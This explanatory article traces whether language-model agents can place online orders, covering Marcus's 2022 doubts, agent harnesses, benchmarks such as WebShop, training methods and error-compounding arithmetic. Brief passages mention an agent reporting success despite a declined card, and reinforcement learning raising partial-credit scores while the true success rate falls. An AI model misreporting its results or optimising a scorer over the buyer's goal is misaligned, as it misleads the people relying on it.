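# Can large language models complete real-world tasks on their own, such as ordering goods online, and what would show it?

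## The 2022 claim that chatbots could not place an order

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained to predict text. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Other software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again until the reply is complete. Developers can train such a model further to answer questions, follow instructions or issue commands to other software. A chatbot is a product that lets a person exchange messages with a language model or an older dialogue program. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Its fluency soon led people to ask whether such a program could do a job in addition to writing about one. Buying something from an online shop is a convenient test because the job is ordinary, most adults can do it, and it is easy to check whether the right parcel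 arrived.

In its first months, ChatGPT could only take in text and produce text. It had no browser to look up prices, no shop accounts and no payment card, so it could give advice about batteries but could not order them. In *ChatGPT plugins*, the March 2023 announcement that first connected the chatbot to outside services, OpenAI wrote that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". The company added that this text might contain useful instructions, but another process was needed to follow them.

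### The steps of an order

Suppose a person asks for a pack of AAA batteries for under $15, delivered by Friday. The task has at least seven parts, though a practised shopper finishes it in a few minutes and hardly notices them.

| Step | In the battery order | What ChatGPT could contribute in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | AAA size, one pack, less than $15, Friday at the latest | Restate it, or ask whether the $15 includes shipping |
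| Search | Find AAA batteries that a shop has in stock today | Suggest search terms |
| Compare | Weigh price, pack size and delivery date across listings | Compare listings that the person pasted in |
| Fill the basket | Add one pack of the right kind | Nothing |
| Enter the address | Give the address and pick shipping that arrives by Friday | Nothing |
| Pay | Authorise a charge to a card or account | Nothing |
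| Confirm | Check that the shop accepted the order, with the right item, price and date | Explain a confirmation message that the person pasted in |

A task is completed end to end when the change the person requested has happened in the world and the result is confirmed. An order for batteries is incomplete if nobody pays for the basket, or if C batteries arrive when the person asked for another size. Autonomy is a separate measure of how much of the task goes ahead without human action between the instruction and the result. If a program fills the basket and the person types in the card number, the order can still be completed, but with less autonomy. If a program buys the wrong batteries without human involvement, it has acted with full autonomy but failed at the task.

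An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next one. An agent sent to buy the batteries could open a shop's page, find that the cheapest pack ships on Monday, and go back to look for another. ChatGPT in December 2022 was not an agent, although a few research systems already acted on web pages.

### Alexa, which could order but not converse

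By 2022, machines that took spoken orders had been on sale for years. Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, matched what a customer said to a command that programmers had prepared, and some of these commands were for shopping. Strata-gee, a consumer electronics trade site, gives the example of a customer who orders a new box of Tide detergent by telling Alexa to do it. Amazon sold most of the devices at cost. It planned to make money "when people use our devices", according to an internal document quoted in Silicon UK's *Amazon Alexa Labelled ‘Colossal Failure’*. The company also sought outside partners so that customers could buy a Domino's pizza or call an Uber by voice.

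Strata-gee reports that, according to company documents leaked in 2018, only about 2 percent of Echo owners shopped by voice, and 90 percent of those who tried it never tried again. Slashdot's *Amazon Alexa Is a 'Colossal Failure,' On Pace To Lose $10 Billion* reports that by Alexa's fourth year people were speaking to it about a billion times a week, mostly to play music or ask about the weather. It suggests that not many people want to trust an AI with their money, or to buy something without seeing a picture or reading reviews. In November 2022, Fortune (2022) cited newspaper reports that Amazon's devices division had been losing more than $5 billion a year and would be hit hardest by roughly 10,000 layoffs.

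Ordinary software could therefore place an order well before 2022, if the customer already knew what to buy and used a phrase the software recognised. The fact that so few people used it is evidence about trust and convenience, but only weak evidence about what the software could do. Alexa could not handle requests that its programmers had not foreseen. Language models seemed good at handling such requests, so combining them with software like Alexa looked like an obvious step.

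### Marcus's five reasons

On 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT was released, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *How come smart assistants have virtually no ability to converse*. He was responding to a doctoral student who had asked why Amazon's Alexa seemed so clumsy beside GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Marcus thought it unlikely that Amazon's engineers had missed the research, that licence fees had put the company off, or that it was short of computing power or data. He offered five other guesses and suspected that all of them played a part.

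Marcus's first guess was that language models are too unreliable, since people stop using an assistant that often errs. Amazon would rather have customers trust Alexa with timers and music than sell them something broader that they soon abandon. His second was that the models are unruly. Nobody knew how to ensure that one would never insult users, give bad advice or make things up, and Marcus cited the recent failure of Galactica, a model for scientific text from Facebook's parent company, Meta. His third was that any such episode could damage Amazon's brand or lead to lawsuits. His fourth was that Alexa has to do things in the world, such as turning on lights, and customers who could chat freely with it would expect it to do far more than it could, even wash the dishes.

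Marcus's last guess was that language models produce "words, not actions (and not API calls either)". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program accepts from another. For example, a shop's phone app sends the shop's computers such a command when it puts an item in a basket. Marcus argued that a sentence from GPT-3 could not control anything unless somebody built a second system to turn sentences into actions, and that nobody knew how to do that reliably. The post concludes that such models were not, and might never be, a good technology for reliably working out what a user intends, and that a product fit for millions of homes was "still a long, long way away".

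Insults and lawsuits explain why a company with a brand to protect would keep such a model away from its customers. Whether the model could buy batteries depends instead on its reliability and on the gap between words and actions. The Decoder's *Why Alexa still can't carry on fluent dialogues despite significant AI progress*, a news report on the post, reduced all five reasons to reliability. That fits most of the list, but part of the gap between words and actions is a lack of connection to other systems, which greater accuracy would not fix. Even with perfect knowledge of batteries, ChatGPT would have had no way to buy any.

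The missing connection was also the easier part to supply. An API call is a short piece of text that names a command and gives a few details, such as a product number and a quantity, so a program that predicts text can write one and ordinary software can send it. The Decoder noted that the startup Adept and Google's SayCan project were already working on the link. It is harder to produce the right call every time, for example with the product number for AAA batteries rather than C batteries. Marcus mentions that mix-up as a fault of Amazon's product search, and suspects a language model is behind it. At scale, the error rate must be very low, because an assistant that handles a billion requests a week and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a million mistakes a week.

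In December 2022, *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reprinted the five reasons and called them sensible. Its readers then argued over the remark about words and actions. Philip Taylor had supposed that a language model must hold some representation of what its sentence means, which an API could pass on to a robot. The linguist Mark Liberman answered that these systems contain no explicit model of meaning, only patterns in how words occur together. Michael Watts compared the models to people with a form of aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, who speak fluently without understanding. In Watts's simplified account, such a patient can describe a lion well but cannot point to one at the zoo. Watts thought people had overrated chatbots because they tested them through verbal exchanges, whereas an assistant's job is to act.

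The comparison is useful because it implies a prediction. If the comparison holds, a language model connected to a shop's website should be able to write a good paragraph about AAA batteries but fail to pick them out from a page of listings. It is hard to settle by argument whether the model has a representation of meaning, but anyone can test this prediction by checking which pack the model adds to the basket.

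Amazon later built a version of Alexa around a language model, but progress was slow. Internal documents obtained by Fortune (2024) gave at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the product, and all of them passed without an announcement. The delay fits Marcus's forecast, though the causes only partly match the five guesses. Fortune reported that Amazon was short of data for training the model, which Marcus had thought impossible, and employees complained that executives favoured the company's cloud business in allocating resources. The assistant as a whole also sometimes got worse when separate teams, such as those for music and home devices, tuned the model for their own purposes.

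### After the release of ChatGPT

In early December 2022, a forecaster published *Updating my AI timelines* on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in the future of AI. The forecaster had long expected slow progress but now expected faster progress, in part because ChatGPT had weakened their doubt that a language model could reason reliably through a long series of steps in which one mistake spoils the rest. A commenter was not persuaded, objecting that even with 2022 almost finished, "I can't get a GPT instance to order me a USB stick online". The commenter did not think such tools would become effective at doing any task autonomously, and would not count fooling people, as in a Turing test, or forcing a company's customers to deal with it through a chatbot as success.

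The sceptic aimed the remark at another participant, who a year and a half earlier had published a detailed story of how AI would develop up to 2026. The forecaster replied that the story contained no prediction of a purchase by 2022, and that ordering the USB stick should "work fine by 2024". Asked where they differed, the sceptic made three predictions. Nobody would use AI unsupervised where correctness matters, with fully automated access to money or other valuable resources. Applications would continue to almost work, with splashy examples but little real deployment. And AI would manage only short, self-contained tasks that required neither a long attention span nor trade-offs between several complicated objectives.

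The forecaster feared that the criteria would later change, and asked whether an assistant that browsed the web and bought things on Amazon, with its owner's permission, would violate these expectations. The sceptic thought a program could plausibly find the best deal on a laptop model the buyer had already named, but not that it could follow a standing instruction to replace the owner's laptop whenever a worthwhile new one came out, completely unsupervised and with direct access to a bank account. The standing instruction was an example of what the sceptic had meant by several complicated objectives. To show where correctness matters, the sceptic compared a spam filter, which makes a huge number of identical decisions and can get some of them wrong without serious harm, with an AI that orders all the materials for a factory and can halt the whole operation with one stupid error.

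Mistakes in ordering batteries matter more than mistakes in a spam filter but less than mistakes in a factory. A buyer who received the wrong pack would be out $15 and have to return it, so they could tolerate an occasional failure. By the sceptic's own account, the battery order is among the easier cases, so success with it would not resolve the doubt about the bank account.

The products of 2023 could do slightly more of the steps in placing an order. In March, OpenAI introduced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT draw on other services. Its own browsing plugin could fetch information from the web but would not carry out transactions or submit forms, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023). With a plugin from Instacart, a grocery delivery service, users could fill a shopping cart inside ChatGPT. The software then redirected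 them to complete the transaction themselves, according to Computing's *ChatGPT gets online at last*.

That was still roughly true in September 2023, when *LLMs and Tool Use*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, used ordering pizza as its example. A language model could recommend toppings and draft what to say to the restaurant on the phone, "but most AI tools can't place the order, not even online". Google's Assistant, by then seven years old, could fill out an online order form and even speak to a restaurant in a synthetic voice, but it could not choose the restaurant or guess what the customer would like. Schneier and Sanders expected a combination of the two to manage the whole task if it had access to menus, past conversations and a digital wallet. They treated placing the order as a matter of connecting parts that already existed, and pointed to a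 plan by Microsoft researchers to give language models access to millions of APIs. They were less sure how well this would work, because nobody had built language models to operate tools.

### Three readings of the claim

"Chatbots cannot place an order" can mean at least three things, and evidence that would sink one of them may leave another untouched.

If the 2022 claim is about products, it means that no chatbot built on a language model and available to the public in late 2022 would buy goods when instructed to. One counterexample from that period, backed by dated documentation and a customer's confirmed order, would refute it. Alexa doesn't qualify, because its ordering ran on prepared commands. Products launched later don't qualify either, which makes the claim easy to defend and rather uninformative about the technology. Such a claim has to be checked again each year, as Schneier's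 remark had to be for 2023.

As a claim about systems, it means that no software built around a text-predicting model could enable it to complete an order. Marcus did not go that far. In the post, he allows for a second system that turns sentences into actions and doubts only that anyone could make it dependable. Here too, a single genuine case would refute the claim, but it would need a record of what the system saw and did, and a confirmation from a real shop that matches the instruction. No person may have stepped in, and the model must have chosen the actions itself, without a script written for that purchase. A defender of the claim could still object that a model trained further to issue commands is no longer the kind of model people were discussing in 2022. That would keep the claim literally true but make it much less interesting, because the dispute was about what could be made out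 of language models.

The claim about reliability is that no such model will ever place orders dependably enough for people to leave the job to it. Refuting this would take a high success rate over many attempts in working shops, with blocked and abandoned attempts included in the count. A demonstration is not enough, because reliability is a rate. If a system completes ten battery orders out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as about 26 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes roughly 300 orders without a failure.

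Continued use would also be evidence, if many people kept letting a program spend their money after its first mistakes. The forecaster on LessWrong suggested 100,000 daily paying users as a mark of a working product. Failures can make the claim about reliability more plausible each year, but they can't prove that chatbots will never be reliable. Marcus hedged this point with "may never be" and put no date on the "long, long way". Testing the claim also requires a threshold for reliability, which depends on the purchase. One wrong order in fifty may be bearable when the order is for batteries and the buyer sees the basket before paying. The same rate would be hard to accept from a program that buys laptops from its owner's bank account without asking.

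## How a language model operates a website

Marcus's phrase "words, not actions" describes a language model on its own quite accurately. It is a weaker objection to a system built around one, because a shop's computers respond to a short text command in the same way whether a person or a program sent it.

To let a model press buttons, developers define a small set of commands and write a program that carries them out. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands. If the model wrote "Search" and a query, the software ran a web search. If it wrote "Clicked on link" and a link's number, the software opened that page. Any other text counted as an invalid action and only used up one of the model's allotted steps.

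Carrying out a command like `click(24)` is ordinary programming, so Marcus's doubt about reliability comes down to whether the model chooses the right number.

### The loop

The software around the model, called the harness, shows it the page, carries out its commands and sets its limits. At each step, the harness gives the model the person's instruction, the list of permitted commands, the current page and some record of earlier steps. The model writes a command, often after a few sentences of reasoning. The harness checks the command's format and passes it to a browser through an automation tool such as Playwright. The page changes, the harness captures the new version, and the next step begins.

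Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, write the probability that the model chooses a given action as π(aₜ | I, oₜ, h). Here aₜ is the action at step t, I is the instruction, oₜ is the page as presented to the model, and h is the history of earlier pages and actions. The formula has the same form as ordinary text prediction, in which a model predicts the next text from the text so far. The model keeps choosing actions until it writes a command to stop or runs out of steps. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps and counted longer attempts as failures.

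The history matters because the model has no record of earlier steps except what the harness gives it. WebGPT's harness started the model afresh at each step with a written summary of the situation. Enomoto and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, completed 55.8 percent of tasks when it saw only the current page and 58.8 percent when it also saw the previous four steps. In the battery order, a model without history could open the page for a pack, find that it ships too late, go back to the listings and open the same page again.

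### Three ways of showing a page

A web page reaches the browser as HTML, the code that describes its text, links and layout. The harness can pass this code straight to the model, but the code is often long. Enomoto and colleagues used WorkArena, a test with 330 office tasks such as filling in forms and ordering items. The HTML of one WorkArena page runs from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a single box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML. A model can miss the label, the box and the error message among the rest of the code.

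Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, an outline of the page meant for screen readers and other aids for people with disabilities. It lists headings, links, buttons and boxes, and leaves out most of the decoration. Vardanyan's weight box takes up two entries. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common format that gives each item a number, a role, a name and a value, so a battery listing might read `[24] link "AAA batteries, 20-pack, $11.49"`. The tree depends on the shop's code. If the developers left a button without a label, the tree shows the model that there is a button but not what it does. The tree may also fail to show that a pop-up window is covering half the page.

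A screenshot does show the pop-up, along with colours and product photos. Screenshots also work for software that supplies no usable outline, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers and phones, uses only screenshots for its main results. But a screenshot shows only what fits on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button that a text-based agent already has in its list. It can also easily misread or miss small print and tightly packed items.

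The best page format depends on the model. In the experiment by Enomoto and colleagues, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8 percent with the accessibility tree to 73.3 percent with HTML. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model, fell from 46.4 to 27.6 percent. The HTML included layout information, such as which element lies on top of another, and the stronger models clicked covered buttons less often when they had it. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b more often named elements that did not exist. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's gain came from filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts. On the 90 tasks that involved ordering from a catalogue, HTML made hardly any difference to GPT-5.1, but those tasks accounted for 11.2 of the 18.8 percentage points that gpt-oss-20b lost.

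On WorkArena, with the same harness and the same accessibility tree, success ranged from zero for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to 55.8 percent for GPT-5.1. This range is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, that the design of the harness decides success and the model's ability does not. The claim about the harness is plausible, given how much a change of page format can affect success.

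### Three ways of acting on it

A command also has to identify its target. The model can name an element from the list, give the coordinates of a point on the screen, or call a function in the shop's software instead of using the page.

| Target | Command | What the harness does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named element | `click(24)` | Finds element 24 and clicks it | Nothing on the page has that number, or a pop-up covers the element |
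| Screen coordinates | `click(640, 312)` | Clicks at that point on the screen | The point falls on the item next to the right one |
| Structured tool call | `add_to_cart("AAA-20", 1)` | Sends the command to the shop's software | The command works, but the product code is for another product |

Models that click by coordinates have the most trouble with small targets. Vardanyan tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 and saw it spend several minutes on a simple calendar, where each day was a square 24 pixels wide. One remedy is to draw numbered labels on the screenshot, so that the model picks a number and the harness works out the position. The agent in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) receives both a labelled screenshot and an accessibility tree with matching numbers. On a crowded page, though, the labels overlap so much that the model can't read them.

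Structured calls avoid this clicking, and some shops now publish commands that agents can call. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared the two approaches in four simulated shops. One set of agents read the accessibility tree and clicked, while another used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer commands to a model. Averaged over four models, the clicking agents took 291 seconds per task and the MCP agents took 62. The clicking agents reached an F1 score of 0.67 and the MCP agents 0.75. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses suitable offers or includes unsuitable ones.

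Agents using structured calls still made mistakes about products. In searches for a specified item, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with MCP included the wrong variant 14 times, the kind of error that can lead an agent to order the wrong size of battery. Clicking through pages sometimes worked better. GPT-4.1 completed all 15 cart and checkout tasks that way, which no agent with structured calls did, although the newer GPT-5 completed only two-thirds of them by clicking.

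Somebody also has to write structured calls before an agent can use them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that the field had long been held up "by people writing connectors". An agent that can use ordinary pages needs no connector, so it can at least try any shop a person can visit.

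### The battery order, step by step

The trace below is an invented example of the loop at an imaginary shop. The agent reads an accessibility tree and refers to page elements by number. It is Tuesday, and the buyer has already logged in, saved an address and a card, and given permission to pay. Prices include tax.

| Step | What the model sees | Command | Result | Where an error would enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
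| 1 | Home page with search box [4] | `search(4, "AAA batteries")` | Listings appear | A vague query brings up chargers and torches |
| 2 | [21] AA 20-pack, $10.99; [24] AAA 20-pack, $11.49; [27] AAA 36-pack, $17.99 ($0.50 each) | `click(24)` | The AAA 20-pack's page opens | Wrong click: [21] opens the AA pack. Misread price: taking $0.50 for the price of the 36-pack |
| 3 | [31] Buy once, $11.49; [32] Monthly delivery, $10.34, already selected | `click(31)` | The shop selects a single purchase | Misread price: $10.34 looks cheaper but starts a subscription |
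| 4 | [35] Add to basket | `click(35)` | A pop-up advertises a charger | A second click on [35] adds another pack |
| 5 | [41] Add charger, $9.99; [42] No thanks | `click(42)` | The pop-up closes and the basket opens | Wrong click: [41] adds the charger |
| 6 | One AAA 20-pack, $11.49; [50] Checkout | `click(50)` | Delivery page opens | The model overlooks an extra item in the basket |
| 7 | [61] Free, arrives Monday, already selected; [62] $2.99, arrives Thursday | `click(62)` | The total becomes $14.48 | Leaving [61] selected misses Friday |
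| 8 | Total $14.48; [65] Continue | `click(65)` | Review page opens | Misread price: checking $11.49 against the limit and ignoring delivery |
| 9 | One AAA 20-pack, $14.48, arrives Thursday; [70] Place order | `click(70)` | The shop charges the card | Any earlier error that the model has missed now costs money |
| 10 | Order number, item, total and date | `finish("Ordered, arriving Thursday")` | The loop ends | The model reports success although the page shows a declined card |

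The browser catches some of these errors. If the model writes `click(240)` and the page has no such element, the browser returns an error and the model can try again. Clicking on the AA pack in step 2 produces no error, because the browser has done what the command required. Researchers use "grounding" to mean matching a command to the right thing on the page. Enomoto and colleagues, however, count a grounding error only when the browser rejects the action, so by their count an agent could buy the wrong batteries without making any grounding errors.

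The later pages repeat the size, price and delivery date, so the model has several chances to notice a mistake before step 9, though a longer route also gives it more opportunities for error.

### What already existed in 2022

Researchers were training software to use web pages years before ChatGPT. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform where agents carried out web tasks with keyboard and mouse actions. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) explained why such tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. One mistake can ruin an entire flight booking, so an untrained agent rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. The paper's practice set, MiniWoB++, consists of small web pages that require clicking, typing, dragging or filling in a form. By February 2022, the system in *A data-driven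 approach for learning to control computers* had matched the average human score on MiniWoB++, after training on recordings of people and then by trial and error. But these were toy pages, and the systems were not large language models.

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text browser. At first GPT-3 could not produce commands in the browser's format, so Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and another model, trained on human preferences, picked one. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56 percent of the time. WebGPT only looked up information and did not make purchases, but it was a text predictor operating a browser eleven months before Marcus's post.

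Shopping followed in July 2022. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and collected 12,087 instructions from crowd workers. An agent could type a search or choose a button, and each attempt ended when it chose "Buy". The score for a purchase was

type match × (matching attributes + matching options + price point) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

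A product earns one point for price if it is within the limit and none otherwise. The type match lowers the score for a product of an obviously different kind. Suppose the instruction asks for alkaline batteries (one attribute), size AAA and a pack of 20 (two options), for less than $15. An alkaline 20-pack of AA batteries for $11 meets three of the four conditions and earns 0.75 if the type matches fully, even though the batteries would not fit a device that takes AAA. Yao and colleagues therefore also reported a success rate, which counts only perfect scores, but neither measure included a delivery date.

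The best WebShop models succeeded about 29 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the best of the trained human shoppers. A simple rule that pasted the instruction into the search box and bought the first result succeeded 9.6 percent of the time. When the researchers kept that search but let a program with access to the hidden scoring choose the product and options, success rose to 85.4 percent. A suitable product was therefore usually in the results, and most of the difficulty was in choosing the right product and options.

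Yao and colleagues also tested their models on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using 100 instructions and no further training, and scored the products the models chose. The two trained models achieved 25 and 27 percent on Amazon and 21 percent on eBay, while people achieved 65 percent on Amazon and 40 percent on eBay. The models were built on BART and BERT, which are far smaller than GPT-3, so the test did not use the strongest language models available in 2022.

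In October 2022, two of the same researchers and a team at Google tested the company's much larger model, PaLM-540B, on WebShop (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022, *ReAct*). They gave it one worked example of a purchase and no training on the task. The model could write "thoughts" between commands, such as a note that an item came in the right size and seemed good to buy. A thought changes nothing in the shop, but it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next command. The model's success rate was 40.0 percent with thoughts and 30.1 percent without them. According to the paper's ethics statement, models "cannot really buy products" on WebShop.

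Researchers disagree about why the method helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's performance on tasks such as a text-based household game to worked examples that closely resembled the test, and finds no benefit from mixing thoughts with actions. If that is also true for shopping, the 40 percent result still stands, but it is weaker evidence that the model could cope with an unfamiliar shop.

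Companies and hobbyists were connecting models to ordinary browsers at the same time. Adept announced *ACT-1* on 14 September 2022. The model worked through a Chrome extension, received a simplified version of the page, and could click, type and scroll. The Decoder reports that in one video it searched a real estate site for a home for a family of four. Adept had sped up the videos and gave no success rate, so they show that the loop could work but not how often it did.

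Two weeks later, the technology investor Nat Friedman (2022) posted a demonstration of GPT-3 controlling a browser and called it "quite flakey". The program, natbot, used Playwright to open the browser and passed GPT-3 a text version of the page (Willison, 2022). Friedman credited an earlier experiment by Sharif Shameem, who had given GPT-3 access to Chrome and the objective "please buy me Airpods". Shameem called the outcome "pretty interesting" but did not report a purchase.

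All of this was public before Marcus's post of 22 November 2022. The claim that no system built around a text predictor could complete an order was therefore already contested when people made it, but not yet refuted, because none of these projects had documented a paid order from a real shop. The results fit Marcus's own, narrower doubt much better than they fit the broader claim. People knew how to turn a model's words into actions, but on the best available test of shopping those actions were wrong more than half the time.

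### Steering a phone to Amazon

The systems of 2022 mostly relied on text versions of pages. *GPT-4V in Wonderland* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MM-Navigator, which used GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, to work from iPhone screenshots. The model could describe what to tap but was bad at giving the coordinates, so the researchers numbered the icons and buttons and let it choose a number.

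In separate tests of 55 instructions each, GPT-4V described a suitable action in 90.9 percent of cases and picked the right place to tap in 74.5 percent. Some failures came from how the screen was marked. If a "+" button had no number, the model could not select it and might choose another. In a longer demonstration, the model was told to shop for a milk frother costing between $50 and $100 and worked through a series of screens towards a purchase on Amazon. Freethink reported this under the headline *GPT-4 is able to buy stuff on Amazon, researchers say*, but explained a few paragraphs in that the agent did not purchase anything. Even if it had, one successful purchase would not have shown how often the model succeeds.

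The gap between 90.9 and 74.5 percent resembles Michael Watts's example of a patient who can describe a lion but not point to one. GPT-4V had more trouble pointing than describing, even with numbers to help it, but the weakness was only partial and has since shrunk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in screenshots, up from 76.9 percent for the company's previous model.

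### Training a model to use a computer

MM-Navigator used a general model with no special training for phones. Companies then began to train models for the job. Anthropic was first to market with an agent that could use a computer, according to Fortune (2026). Its October 2024 release gave Claude models tools to click, type and navigate, Vardanyan writes. OpenAI followed in 2025 with products including ChatGPT agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that a member of the team traced the project back to the 2017 research, and that its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

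The companies disclose little about how they train their models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not describe the tasks on which the model practised using a computer. In published research, training usually begins with imitation. People carry out tasks, software records each page and action, and the model learns to predict the action from the page. WebShop trained its clicking model on 9,558 such choices. An agent trained by trial and error alone, without this stage, did worse than the rule that bought the first search result, which is the problem Liu and colleagues had described.

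In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each outcome, and training makes the commands from better attempts more likely. In WebShop, the adjustment depended on R − V, where R is the reward that followed a command and V is the reward the model predicted from that page. Suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and that attempts starting from the battery listings succeed 40 percent of the time, so an accurate V is 0.4. R − V is then 0.6 for a successful attempt, which makes its commands more likely, and −0.4 for a failed one, which makes its commands less likely, including any sensible ones. Over many attempts, the sensible commands become more likely overall because they appear more often in the successes.

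An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs imitation sites to practise on, because on live sites it would place thousands of unwanted orders, and the shops would keep changing their stock and layout. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates sandboxes, imitation shops modelled on real ones, for about $60 each. A sandbox can return to the same starting state after every attempt. Each task comes with an instruction and a program that checks the agent's trajectory, the full record of what it saw and did, and marks it as a pass or a fail. ShopGym is mainly for testing agents, but reinforcement learning needs the same kinds of sandboxes, tasks and checking programs.

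The model learns whatever the scoring program rewards, which may differ from what the buyer wants. In WebShop, reinforcement learning with partial credit raised the average score from 59.9 to 62.4, but the success rate fell slightly, from 29.1 to 28.7 percent. The agent visited fewer than five pages per attempt, down from 9.4, and got better at finding the right type of product at the right price but worse at selecting options such as size and colour. Pass-or-fail scoring removes the reward for a near miss, provided that the program checks everything the buyer asked for. If the program checks the batteries and the price but not whether they will arrive by Friday, training does not teach the agent to check the delivery date.

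## Errors over many steps

A model that almost always picks the right button still has to pick it at every step of an order. Marcus's point about unreliability and the LessWrong forecaster's old doubt about long series of steps combine into a general argument against agents. A program that predicts text will sometimes predict the wrong text, so it is almost certain to go wrong in a long enough task.

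The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task, then the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Steps the agent gets right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 30 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which half of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 5% | 23 steps |
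| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

The invented battery order took ten commands, and a search across several shops could easily take 30. An agent that gets 97 percent of steps right would fail at most of those longer orders. By the same formula, small gains in accuracy make a large difference. Cutting the error rate from 3 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises success over 30 steps from 40 to 97 percent. With a tenth of the error rate, an agent can do a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Language models would need an error rate of about one in 3,000 steps to succeed at 99 percent of 30-step orders, but the formula does not show that they must fail at shopping.

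### Why the formula misleads

Errors are rarely independent. If an agent makes 90 errors across 100 orders of 30 steps each, its error rate is 3 percent per step. If those errors are independent, they spoil about 60 orders. But if the agent misreads a page and keeps acting on the misreading, so that errors come in runs of ten within the same order, the same 90 errors spoil at most nine orders.

The per-step success rate p can mislead when it comes from tests of single steps that each begin on a correct page, because an agent halfway through a real order may be continuing from its own mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI, describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan for a task, so that the models only had to carry it out. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors made errors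 at later steps more likely. When Alibaba's model Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn.

An agent can also undo many of its errors. If it opens the page for AA batteries, it can go back, and if it adds a charger to the basket, it can remove it. If the error rate per step is e and the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the probability of success over n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. When e is 3 percent, repairing half of the errors raises the probability of success over 30 steps from 40 to about 64 percent. Repairing nine-tenths raises it to 91 percent.

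An agent that has chosen the wrong pack can correct it in a few clicks before placing the order, but afterwards the buyer has to cancel or return it and may not get the right batteries by Friday, even with a refund. A check just before payment is therefore more useful than an equally good check elsewhere. In the example with 97 percent accuracy, about 60 percent of orders contain an error by the thirtieth step. If a final comparison of size, price and delivery date with the instruction caught nine-tenths of the faulty orders, and the agent could then fix them, 94 percent of orders would come out right.

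Such a check works only if the model can recognise its own errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking a model to reconsider can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and recommends that tests count these cases as well as successful corrections. Experiments can also overstate how well self-correction works by using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, since a shopping agent would not have those answers.

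### Succeeding every time

A buyer who has an agent order batteries every few months wants it to get the order right each time. A success rate averaged over many different tasks doesn't show whether it will. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in the test. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run several candidate programs through automatic checks and keep one that works, but it is poorly suited to shopping because a customer can't place several orders and keep only the correct one.

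To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for each task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three attempts out of four. The four attempts form six possible pairs, and both attempts succeed in three of them, so pass^2 is 50 percent. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100 percent.

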